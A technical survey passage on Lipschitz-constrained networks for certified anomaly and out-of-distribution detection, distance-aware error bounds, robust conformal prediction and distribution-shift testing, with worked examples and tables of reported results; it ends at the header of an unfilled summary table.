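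Defenders of distance awareness can reply that Liu and colleagues defined it for any distance suited to the data, not just pixel distance. Venkataramanan and Denzler propose extending their penalty to task-specific similarity measures, but they leave this to future work, so their results do not show how much it would help.

In a second experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to learn 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and gave the networks r instead of the two coordinates. The ensemble's error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at directions absent from the training data, but 4.88 at unfamiliar values of r. Distance in the original coordinates would flag both kinds of new input, whereas distance in r would flag only those on which the networks failed. In the sine example, a distance that treated values of u as equal when they differ by 2π would similarly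 separate the determined points from the rest. But in both cases, choosing the right distance requires knowing much about the function in advance.

The alternative is to learn the distance from data. Suppose that e is a trained encoder and we define the distance between two inputs as

d(x, x′) = ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖.

A feature extractor can satisfy both Lipschitz bounds with respect to d and still collapse. If e gives a cat x and a dog x′ the same encoding, d(x, x′) is 0, so the lower bound L₁·d(x, x′) is also 0. The lower bound therefore guarantees separation only between inputs that e encodes differently.

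A large encoder trained on varied images preserves more of the differences between inputs. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data improved detection, but slowly. They also trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a very large vision transformer, using labelled examples of both ImageNet photographs and difficult OOD images. Its AUROC was still below 95%. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

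Examples of unfamiliar inputs can also teach a network which differences matter. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outliers, it became better at detecting most of the new classes they tested. It did not become better at detecting handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers, and its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

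The Gaussian processes in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark learned their own simple distance, with a separate length scale for each column of the table. This suits prediction, because a column that doesn't influence the outcome can have a very long length scale, so that differences in that column barely affect the distance. But it brings back the problem in van Amersfoort and colleagues' example, where the label depends only on the first of two coordinates. A length scale learned from those labels could make (1, 1000) look almost as familiar as (1, 0).

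## Certified anomaly scores from 1-Lipschitz networks

For any choice of distance, if a detector's score has Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by a distance d changes the score by at most L times d. Suppose familiar inputs have high scores, the detector raises an alarm below 0, and L is 1. If an input scores −0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can turn off the alarm. This guarantee is called a certificate because it covers every such change, including untested ones. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

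In principle, the same limit applies to SNGP. With one training point, the Gaussian process variance 1 − exp(−d²) changes by at most 0.86 per unit of distance between features, so the score's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.86·L₂. But ten residual blocks whose branches each have a Lipschitz constant of 6 allow an L₂ of 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, so the certificate is too loose to be useful.

A 1-Lipschitz network, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, gives useful certificates. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the largest logit was 10.2 above the next one, but a change to the image of length about 0.07 closed that gap. The 1-Lipschitz network guaranteed its prediction against every change shorter than 0.24.

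### Learning a signed distance

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) applies 1-Lipschitz networks to one-class classification, in which the model learns from normal examples and has to flag everything else. The score approximates the signed distance function S, where S(x) is the distance from x to the boundary of the region that normal data occupy, with a positive sign if x is inside the region and a negative sign if it is outside.

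If normal data fill the interval from −1 to 1, then S(x) = 1 − |x|, so the input 0 scores 1 and the input 3 scores −2. Moving an input cannot change its distance from the boundary by more than the length of the move, so S is 1-Lipschitz. Its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere, which makes its certificates as large as possible. For example, an input that scores −2 is 2 units from the nearest normal input.

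A network can match this slope only if its layers do not flatten it. Spectral normalization leaves small singular values small, so Béthune and colleagues use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. They obtain them by repeating the update

W ← W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. If every singular value starts at or below 1, none exceeds 1 later, so the upper bound holds even if the process stops early.

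ReLU also flattens slopes, because it discards negative numbers. The network instead uses GroupSort, which splits a layer's numbers into small groups and sorts each group in descending order. In groups of two, (3, −1, 2, 5) becomes (3, −1, 5, 2). To compute |x|, a first layer can turn x into (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and an output layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|. With the same limits on the weights, two ReLU units can do no better than |x|/2. GroupSort does not prevent collapse, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (2, 1), but the certificate needs only the upper bound.

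Training compares normal examples, labelled y = 1, with artificial negative examples, labelled y = −1. It minimises the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss,

λ·max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x),

where f(x) is the network's output. The first term penalises outputs that are on the wrong side of zero or within a margin m of it. The second rewards higher outputs for normal examples and lower ones for negatives. An ordinary network could reduce the second term forever by scaling up its output. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, because its output can rise or fall only as fast as the input moves.

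Béthune and colleagues prove that if the negatives fill the surrounding space except for a gap of 2m around the normal data, the best f equals S + m on the normal and negative examples. In the interval example, this is f(x) = 1 + m − |x|. Their proof assumes that the best f has no penalty from the first term, which is only approximately true. If most negatives lie on one side of the data, a slightly shifted f has a lower loss. A large λ keeps the shift small, and they used 100 or 200.

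Random noise is a poor source of negatives for images, because it rarely lands near the boundary that the network has to learn. The method therefore moves random points towards the current boundary:

1. Draw a random point z from a box that contains the data. For images, the box holds every possible image.
2. Draw a random number η between 0 and 1. Then update z a few times by the rule z ← z − (η/T)·(f(z) + m)·∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖², where T is the number of updates. This is a Newton–Raphson step towards the points where f = −m. Clip z to the box after each update.
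3. Train f on a batch of normal examples and a batch of these negatives.
4. Return to step 1 with the new f.

Suppose f(x) = 1 − |x| and m = 0.05. At the point z = 5, f(z) = −4. One update with η = 1 moves the point to 1.05, just outside the normal data, while η = 0.5 moves it to about 3. Choosing η at random therefore spreads the negatives between the starting points and the boundary.

For speed, Béthune and colleagues made only a few training updates in each round of their experiments. They acknowledge that this loses some of the guarantees about learning the true signed distance. The certificate still holds because it depends only on the network being 1-Lipschitz.

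### Certified AUROC

AUROC is the share of normal–anomalous pairs whose scores are in the right order. An attacker who can change every input by up to ε can lower a normal score by at most ε and raise an anomalous one by at most ε. A correctly ordered pair therefore keeps its order if its scores differ by more than 2ε, and certified AUROC counts only those pairs.

Suppose three normal inputs score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and three anomalies score −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Only the pair (0.3, 0.4) is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9. At ε = 0.15, a pair is guaranteed to stay in the right order if its gap exceeds 0.3, which is true of 6 of the 9 pairs. If the attacker can change only the anomalies, the gap has to exceed only 0.15, which is true of 7 pairs.

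For continuous scores, the certified value is

∫ F₀(t − 2ε)·p₁(t) dt,

where F₀(t) is the share of anomalies that score below t, and p₁ is the density of the normal scores. The formula printed in the paper shifts the scores in the opposite direction, which would make the AUROC rise with ε. The reported results fall with ε, as they should.

Béthune and colleagues treated each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The table shows the average certified AUROC:

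| Radius ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 72/255 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, while changing one pixel from black to white moves an image by at least 1. Results for individual digits also differ widely from the averages. At 72/255, the certified AUROC was still 0.962 when the normal digit was 0 or 1, but only 0.141 when it was 2. Certified AUROC is a lower bound, so a value below 0.5 does not mean that an attack would reverse the ranking.

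Without an attack, the method did about as well on MNIST as Deep SVDD, an established one-class neural network, which scored 0.948. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD and a one-class support vector machine both scored 0.648, well above the signed distance method's 0.574. On larger photographs, a network trained on cats had an AUROC barely above 0.55 for detecting dogs. Béthune and colleagues blame the Euclidean distance between pixels. They describe their network as a parametric version of nearest-neighbour search, so it shares that distance's weaknesses.

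The method did better on tabular data. Over 19 datasets, its average rank was 7.1 among 15 methods, while the best, isolation forests, averaged 4.5. For each dataset, the group reported its method's best result across four margins, which may slightly overstate its performance. None of the other methods in the group's image and tabular tests offered certificates.

A certificate is also valid only if its implementation is correct. Because power iteration tends to underestimate the largest singular value, a certifier that uses it can overstate the safe radius. If it estimates 2.96 for a true value of 3 in each of ten layers, the certified radius comes out 14% too large. Methods that approach the largest singular value from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis that exposed errors in the reference code of GloRo, a certified classifier. In one demonstration, the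 code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although the analysts found adversarial examples within that radius.

### Certificates without a 1-Lipschitz network

Randomized smoothing can certify a detector whose own Lipschitz constant is unknown. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote on whether the input is normal. If 90% of noisy copies would receive the same verdict, the majority verdict stays the same within a radius of 1.28σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Sampling only estimates that percentage, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz constraint, since a suitable transformation of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

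*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) uses smoothing to find defects in products such as bottles and toothbrushes, and reports a certified AUC that covers many alarm thresholds. Its main limitation is that adding noise makes the detector smoother and the certified radius larger, but strong noise hides the defects. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extends certified anomaly detection to time series, using dynamic time warping as the distance so that two series can match even if one runs faster.

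Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and computes limits for every later layer, using ranges instead of slopes. If inputs a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2a − b must lie between 2·0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2·0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The limits are always valid but can be loose. For example, if two units both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives limits of −2 and 2. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some small datasets, no network with one hidden layer can classify every point with an interval-based proof of robustness, even if the points' neighbourhoods are well separated.

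*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bounds to limit a classifier's confidence around OOD images. If the bounds show that no logit can exceed any other by more than 0.5, a ten-class model's confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.5)), or 0.155. The paper's method, GOOD, trains on a large collection of miscellaneous images. For each one, it minimises an upper bound on the confidence across all images that differ from it by at most a chosen amount in every pixel.

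For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the AUROCs were:

| Method | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain on miscellaneous images but doesn't account for changes to them. The strongest guarantee came with the worst detection of unaltered images. Some training outliers showed the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, so forcing low confidence around every outlier also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the confidence bound only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch.

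The conflict disappeared when the two kinds of image were clearly different. A model trained on house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 images when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. But good detection on unaltered images does not ensure a good guarantee. A model trained on handwritten digits detected unaltered letters with an AUROC of 0.990, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033 when each pixel could change by up to 0.3.

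Meinke and Hein's density-ratio method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), bounds the density of familiar inputs divided by that of everything else throughout a ball of inputs. If b is the largest value the bound allows and both kinds of input are equally common, the confidence with K classes is at most

(1/K)·(1 + Kb)/(1 + b).

To keep a ten-class model's confidence below 11%, b must be at most 0.011, so the second density must be at least about 89 times the first throughout the ball.

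One test searched a certified ball around each of 200 random-noise images for the input with the highest confidence. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure detected ordinary noise images well, with an AUROC of 0.988, but its AUROC was 0.000 for the nearby images found by the search. CCU's AUROC was 1.000 in both cases.

CCU's guarantees do not extend to images that resemble the training data, because its Gaussian mixtures are too crude to separate such images from that data. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found the guarantees vacuous for small changes to every pixel, even around noise, because a ball in CCU's rescaled distance has to be very large to contain all such changes.

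Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined the two approaches in ProoD. They trained a small discriminator network to estimate P(in | x), the probability that an input is familiar, using interval bounds around the outliers. An ordinary classifier of any design supplies the class probabilities. ProoD combines these probabilities as in Liu and colleagues' minimax solution, with P(in | x) in place of P(in). Because the classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, the final confidence for K classes is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·P(in | x). If interval bounds keep P(in | x) below 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, a ten-class model's confidence there is at most 0.28. Forcing the discriminator's output weights to be negative also makes the confidence approach 1/K far from the data, under a mild condition that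 held in every case the group checked.

These are the results for CIFAR-10 models on house numbers, again with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel:

| Method | Accuracy | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
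| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD kept the accuracy of an ordinary network and had a higher guarantee than a version of GOOD retrained on a different set of outliers. The gap between ProoD's last two columns is small, so a stronger attack could do little more damage. When trained on CIFAR-100, ProoD had a guaranteed AUROC of only 0.197. When trained on larger photographs of animals, it had a guaranteed AUROC between 0.575 and 0.674 against flowers, aircraft and cars.

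An operator also has to choose an alarm threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, no current method, including theirs, can give a useful bound on the share of altered OOD images accepted. Even a detector with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 therefore has no useful guarantee of how many altered OOD images it will catch at that threshold.

The methods' certified scores are also not directly comparable because they protect against different changes. The signed distance method protects both normal and anomalous inputs against changes of limited total Euclidean length. GOOD and ProoD protect only OOD inputs and limit the change to each pixel. They allow every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.01, which moves the image 0.55 units, well beyond the 0.14 allowed in the signed distance tests. However, only the signed distance tests allow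 a single value to change by 0.1.

### Why a certificate cannot make the alarm sound

A Lipschitz bound can prove that a detector misses an anomaly. Suppose a detector with Lipschitz constant L = 1 flags inputs that score below 0. If a training example x scores 0.5 and an OOD input z lies 0.3 away from it, then z scores at least 0.2, so the detector accepts it.

A larger L would let the score fall more steeply between x and z but would weaken the certificates. With L = 10, an input that scores −0.5 is certified only against changes shorter than 0.05. An exactly bi-Lipschitz feature extractor would keep the features of x and z apart. But the detector still has to turn those features into a single score, and a smooth score changes little over a short distance.

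Part of this limit applies to every detector. If an attacker can move x and z each by half the distance between them, the attacker can make them identical, and no detector can then score one above the other. The avoidable failures occur when an anomaly is close in pixels but obviously different to a person, as images of a cat and a dog can be. A better distance measure could help with these failures, unlike a tighter bound on the same distance.

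Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable but doesn't prove that it is correct. If the signed distance network wrongly gives an anomaly a score of 0.4, the certificate guarantees that the network also accepts every input within 0.4 of that anomaly.

Certified AUROC counts only pairs that the detector ranks correctly by a sufficient gap, so stability alone does not produce a high score. But computing it requires test anomalies. The certified 0.784 on MNIST applies only to particular images of other digits and their neighbourhoods, not to a letter or a smudge. GOOD and ProoD kept some of their guarantees on datasets absent from training, but this generalisation was observed in experiments and is not part of the proof.

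Detection can be guaranteed for adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) bases its detector on the gap between a classifier's two largest logits. If an attacker changes an input's predicted class by moving it at most ε in Euclidean distance, the new input is within ε of a point with a different prediction, so its logit gap is at most √2·Lε. Refusing every input with a gap that small catches every such attack, but also refuses some ordinary inputs near a decision boundary. The guarantee does not extend to OOD inputs, because they need not be near a decision boundary and may have logit gaps as large as those of familiar inputs.

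## Certified error bounds and prediction sets

Certified AUROC limits how much an attacker can disturb the order of a detector's scores, but not how wrong the model's predictions can be. An upper Lipschitz bound on the model can also help limit this error if we make an assumption about the target function.

### The basic bound

Let f be the true function and f̂ the trained model, and let x be a new input at a distance d from its nearest training point x₀. We can get from f(x) to f̂(x) in three steps:

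1. From f(x) to f(x₀). The difference is at most L_true·d, where L_true is the Lipschitz constant of the true function.
2. From f(x₀) to f̂(x₀). This is the model's error at the training point, which we can measure.
3. From f̂(x₀) to f̂(x). The difference is at most L_model·d.

The triangle inequality then gives

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x₀) − f̂(x₀)| + (L_true + L_model)·d.

If the error at the training point is 0.1, the two constants are 3 and 5, and the distance is 0.2, the error at x is at most 0.1 + (3 + 5)·0.2 = 1.7. If the training labels contain noise up to a known size, we add that size to the bound. The bound holds for every training point, so we can compute it for each one and keep the smallest.

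This bound keeps growing with distance, whereas the variance of a Gaussian process levels off. It also needs no lower Lipschitz bound on the model, because d is a distance between inputs rather than features. The bound holds even for a completely collapsed model, which gives every input the same output and has an L_model of 0.

A designer can control L_model with spectral normalization, but L_true is a property of the world, and data can only give a lower bound on it. If two training points are 0.1 apart and their labels differ by 0.4, L_true must be at least 4, or at least 3 if noise may have shifted each label by up to 0.05. No finite dataset can rule out a steeper change between training points. For example, a function that is 0 at two points 0.1 apart could rise to 1 halfway between them and fall back, with a slope of 20, without changing either label. Anyone who uses the bound must therefore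 assume a value for L_true, based for example on a known law of motion.

The bound works poorly for classifiers. The true label jumps between classes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless a gap separates the classes. Distances between images are also large. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image can move it 11.1 units, so even if both Lipschitz constants were only 0.1, the bound would be above 2, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

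### Tighter bounds from splines

*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2025) tightened the bound for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection applies its own learned curve to a single number. The curves are splines, made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. The paper's method, DAREK, places the knots at training points.

Suppose a cubic polynomial agrees with a smooth function at four knots τ₁, …, τ₄. At any x, the two differ by at most

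(M/24)·|(x − τ₁)(x − τ₂)(x − τ₃)(x − τ₄)|,

where M is the largest absolute value of the function's fourth derivative. For the cosine function, M is 1. With knots at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the error at x = 1.5 is therefore at most 0.023, while the basic bound with both constants equal to 1 gives 2·0.5 = 1. Far from the knots, the order reverses. At x = 6, the polynomial bound is 15 and the basic bound is 6. DAREK uses whichever is smaller and adds a term for the network's measured error at the knots. The tighter bound requires a further assumption, since the user now has to know M as well as L_true.

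In a network with two layers, the outer layer can magnify the error of the inner one:

total error ≤ outer error + L_outer·(inner error).

If the inner layer is off by 0.1, the outer layer by 0.05, and L_outer is 4, the total error is at most 4 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. Each trained layer's error is measured against a matching layer of the true function, but the true function has no layers of its own. We can split it into an inner and an outer function in infinitely many ways, and we observe only its final output.

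Ataei and colleagues therefore use one of five rules to divide the whole function's constant among the layers. If the constant is 16 and there are two layers with one unit each, equal division gives each layer 4, since 4·4 = 16. Worst-case division gives each layer the full 16. Linear and logarithmic division give more to the layers that are steeper in the trained network. The fifth rule searches for the division that makes the error bound largest.

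The group tested the rules on a cosine, a smooth function of two variables, a function with jumps, and the two-moons data. The table shows how often the true value fell outside the bounds when they left out the error at the knots:

| Division | Cosine | Smooth, two variables | With jumps | Two moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17.1% | 13.2% | 47.2% | 15.0% |
| Linear | 48.7% | 5.7% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
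| Logarithmic | 17.1% | 17.6% | 55.8% | 20.6% |
| Worst-case | 5.1% | 0.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Optimized | 5.8% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 1.4% |

Worst-case division had the fewest violations but the widest bounds, and Ataei and colleagues preferred equal division for its simplicity. Adding the error at the knots reduced the violation rate with equal division to between 0.2% and 3.7% when they spread that error over all the layers, and to at most 0.5% when they assigned it all to the last layer. Some violations therefore remained, although a worst-case bound should never fail when its assumptions hold. They acknowledge that their divisions may not match the true function.

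Assigning all the error to the last layer also requires the earlier layers to map any two inputs with different true outputs to different features. This requirement rules out harmful feature collapse, and the group suggests enforcing it with bi-Lipschitz constraints. A lower Lipschitz bound is therefore useful when we follow the error through the layers, although the basic inequality did not need one.

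### Replacing most of the splines

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) presents a later version, K-DAREK, which replaces the inner spline layers with small spectrally normalized networks, one for each input coordinate. The model adds up their outputs, and a single layer of splines turns the sums into a prediction. The Lipschitz constant is now split between only two blocks, and each receives its square root, so a constant of 9 gives each block 3.

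Removing spectral normalization hardly changed the model's accuracy, but it increased the average bound on a cosine with values between −10 and 10 from 10 to 2,379.

The inner block then divides its share equally among the input coordinates, which can make its part of the bound too small. Suppose there are ten coordinates and the true function is 9x₁. Moving x₁ by 0.1 changes the true value by 0.9, but this part of the bound grows by only 3·(3/10)·0.1 = 0.09. The method also looks up the nearest training value separately for each coordinate. If the training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input (0, 1) matches a training value in both coordinates, so the inner block adds nothing to the bound even though the nearest training point is 1 unit away. The splines may make up the difference, but the proof of the basic bound does not guarantee this.

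The group compared K-DAREK with other methods on the function cos(x), using 1,000 training points and about 200 parameters for each neural network. For the probabilistic methods, they used three standard deviations as the bound:

| Method | Mean squared error | Violations | Average bound | Prediction time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.002 | 36.4% | 0.02 | 912 |
| Gaussian process with 13 inducing points | 0.092 | 0% | 0.23 | 72 |
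| DUE | 0.036 | 0% | 1.52 | 63 |
| SNGP | 0.019 | 3.7% | 0.41 | 11 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.099 | 2.8% | 0.89 | 68 |
| DAREK | 0.009 | 0.1% | 4.09 | 144 |
| K-DAREK | 0.001 | 0% | 2.07 | 220 |

K-DAREK made the most accurate predictions and had no violations, but its bound was very loose. A cosine stays between −1 and 1, so a model that always predicted 0 and stated an error of at most 1 would also have had no violations, with a bound half as large. The approximate Gaussian process had no violations either, and its bound was nine times tighter than K-DAREK's. K-DAREK took three times as long per prediction as the ensemble, but the group estimates that parallel processing would cut this to 23 milliseconds.

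On six real datasets, including house prices and concrete strength, K-DAREK had no violations on five and a violation rate of 0.75% on the sixth. The exact Gaussian process had a rate of at most 1.7% and predicted more accurately than K-DAREK on all six. The ensemble's rates ranged from 4% to 21%, and DUE's from 24% to 52%. The comparison lists only errors and violations, so it does not show whether K-DAREK's bounds were tight enough to be useful. Ataei and colleagues point out that any bound can avoid violations if it is wide enough.

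They also measured how often uncertainty increases as an input moves away from the nearest knot or similar reference point. In a test that predicted the position of a face from 100 image features, it increased 95% of the time for K-DAREK, 56% for an ensemble, 55% for SNGP, and 100% for DUE and the Gaussian processes. SNGP has no reference points of its own, so they had to choose some for it, which may have lowered its score.

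In a simulation, a car used the bounds to avoid other cars whose behaviour it had to learn. At the lowest acceleration noise, it collided in 1.8% of runs with DAREK and 1.1% with K-DAREK. Each method had 450 runs, so the difference is about three collisions.

### Guessing the target's constant

In nearly all these tests, the group estimated L_true from the training data. To see what happens when the estimate is too low, they trained K-DAREK on 10·cos(x) with some noise and computed the bound with different fractions of the estimated constant:

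| Fraction of the constant | Violations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 |
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 |

The model's typical error was 0.58. With the full Lipschitz constant, the average bound was about 15 times that error, and the few remaining violations came from the noise. With 10% of the constant, the bound looked realistic but failed for almost half of the test points.

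Estimating the Lipschitz constant is hardest where the training data have a gap. One test of this added a bump of height 10, 10·exp(−x²/8), to five different functions and removed all training points between −3 and 3. K-DAREK's bounds contained the true value throughout the gap for all five functions, while SNGP had violation rates of 64% to 79% and DUE of 54% to 98%. A Gaussian process's bounds contained the true value throughout the gap for four of the five functions, and for those four they were 12 to 16 times narrower than K-DAREK's.

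The test was easier than it looks because the bump extended beyond the gap. Its slope reaches 3.03 inside the gap but is already 2.43 at the edge, where there were training data. If the bump had been five times narrower and the function zero everywhere else, the whole bump would have been inside the gap. The training labels and the estimated constant would then have been almost zero, and so would the bound at the centre of the gap, where the true value was 10.

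### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the unknown constant by guaranteeing an average instead of a bound for each input. The model returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The most common version uses labelled calibration data that the model did not see in training:

1. Compute a score for each calibration example that is higher when its correct label fits the model's output less well. For example, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
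2. Sort the scores and choose a threshold. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model returns large sets.

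The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. If a fifth of the photographs show night scenes, a model could have 100% coverage by day and 50% at night. If night scenes later make up half of the photographs, overall coverage falls to 75%, because the new photographs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data.

Adversarial changes to the input can also break the guarantee. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) restores it for changes of limited size. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, a change of length ε can raise the correct label's score by at most Lε, so raising the threshold by Lε is enough. With L = 2 and ε = 0.05, a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.90. A label that scored 0.78 before the attack can score at most 0.88 afterwards, so it stays in the set. The higher threshold makes the sets larger because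 it also admits wrong labels with scores between 0.80 and 0.90.

The group used 1-Lipschitz networks and computed the score of a label y as

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b)/T),

where f_y(x) is the label's logit, and b and T are settings. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz constant of this score is at most 1/(4T), so T = 0.125 gives the L of 2 in the example. A smaller T separates good and bad labels more sharply but requires a larger increase in the threshold.

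They compared their method with one based on randomized smoothing, which used 1,024 noisy copies of each image. The task was ImageNet, with a target of 90% and ε = 0.02:

| Method | Average set size | Coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 s |
| 1-Lipschitz network | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s |

The smoothing method returned all 1,000 classes for every image, which guarantees coverage but gives the user no information. The Lipschitz method was 660 times as fast. The group tested smoothing on only 500 images because it requires so much computation, but the Lipschitz method's sets still averaged 119 labels on a sample of the same size. The group also reports that its method produced smaller sets than competing methods on three datasets of smaller images.

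A set of 111 labels is still too large for most uses, and it protects against only small changes to the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 is one fiftieth of the change from black to white in a single value.

A user who needs small sets can keep the original threshold and calculate how far coverage could fall under attack. With a threshold of 0.80 and Lε = 0.10, every correct label that scores at most 0.70 is certain to stay in its set. If 84% of the labels in a fresh evaluation set score that low, coverage under attack is at least about 84%, minus a correction for sample size. Massena and colleagues proved that, with high probability, such bounds hold for all values of ε at once. The evaluation data must be separate from the calibration data, and the group found an error in an earlier guarantee that arose because it did not account for this.

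Neither guarantee extends to a new distribution. A night scene isn't within 0.02 of a daytime photograph, and no set of labels for a brain scan can be correct if every label is a kind of animal. An ordinary conformal set may be empty for such an input, which a user could treat as a warning, but raising the threshold makes empty sets rarer.

### Accepting or rejecting a shifted test set

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, address a change of distribution directly. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will operate. It either rejects these test inputs or accepts them and returns a model. With high probability, it meets two conditions:

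- If it accepts, the model's root-mean-square error on the test distribution is at most opt + λ + ε.
- If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The bound on test error is relative to a class of neural networks. The lowest training error any network in the class can achieve is opt, the lowest sum of training and test error a single network in the class can achieve is λ, and ε is a margin the user chooses. If opt is 0.10, λ is 0.25 and ε is 0.05, the test error is at most 0.40.

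The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw reference inputs from both distributions. Describe any input by its similarities to all of them, as measured by a kernel. These similarities are the features.
2. Fit a weighted sum of the features to the labelled training examples.
3. Draw fresh inputs from both distributions. Among all weighted sums of the features, find the one whose average square grows most from the training inputs to the test inputs. Call the factor by which it grows ρ.
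4. Reject if ρ is more than slightly above 1, or if any test input lies outside a fixed ball. Otherwise accept.

The difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so if ρ is close to 1, two models that nearly agree on the training inputs must nearly agree on the test inputs. Some unknown network does as well as possible on both distributions. The fitted model is close to this network on the training inputs, so it must also be close to it on the test inputs.

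Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with average squares of 1 and 0.01 on the training inputs and 1 and 0.04 on the test inputs. Then ρ is 4 and the algorithm rejects, although the second feature hardly varied in training. If the average squares fell from training to test, ρ would be at most 1 and the algorithm would accept, because the models could disagree no more on the test inputs than on the training inputs.

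The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the test inputs. It requires the training inputs to be bounded and their features to rarely take extreme values, which ensures that the algorithm accepts when the test inputs follow the training distribution. A second version allows unbounded training inputs if large values are rare enough. Both versions also require bounded labels.

Lipschitz activation functions allow the networks to be approximated by polynomials, which a suitable kernel can represent. The approximation is close at every point inside the ball, so it is also close for any test distribution there. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no such approximation, because a polynomial is continuous and must be off by at least 0.5 somewhere near the jump. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the Lipschitz property also lets them assume less about the training inputs than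 earlier work on classification did.

The guarantee depends on λ, which nobody can compute without test labels. Suppose the test inputs look exactly like the training inputs but every label has the opposite sign. The algorithm accepts, as the second condition requires, and the model is badly wrong. The proof still holds, because no network can fit both sets of labels, so λ is large.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation and data the algorithm needs. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded inputs, the running time grows only polynomially, but the number of fresh inputs in step 3 grows with the twelfth power of 1/ε, so halving ε requires at least 4,096 times as many. For deeper networks with general Lipschitz activations, the running time is exponential in 1/ε. The algorithm also returns its own kernel model, so it can't certify an image classifier that is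 already trained.

### What a user can do with each certificate

| Certificate | What the user assumes | What the proof gives | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
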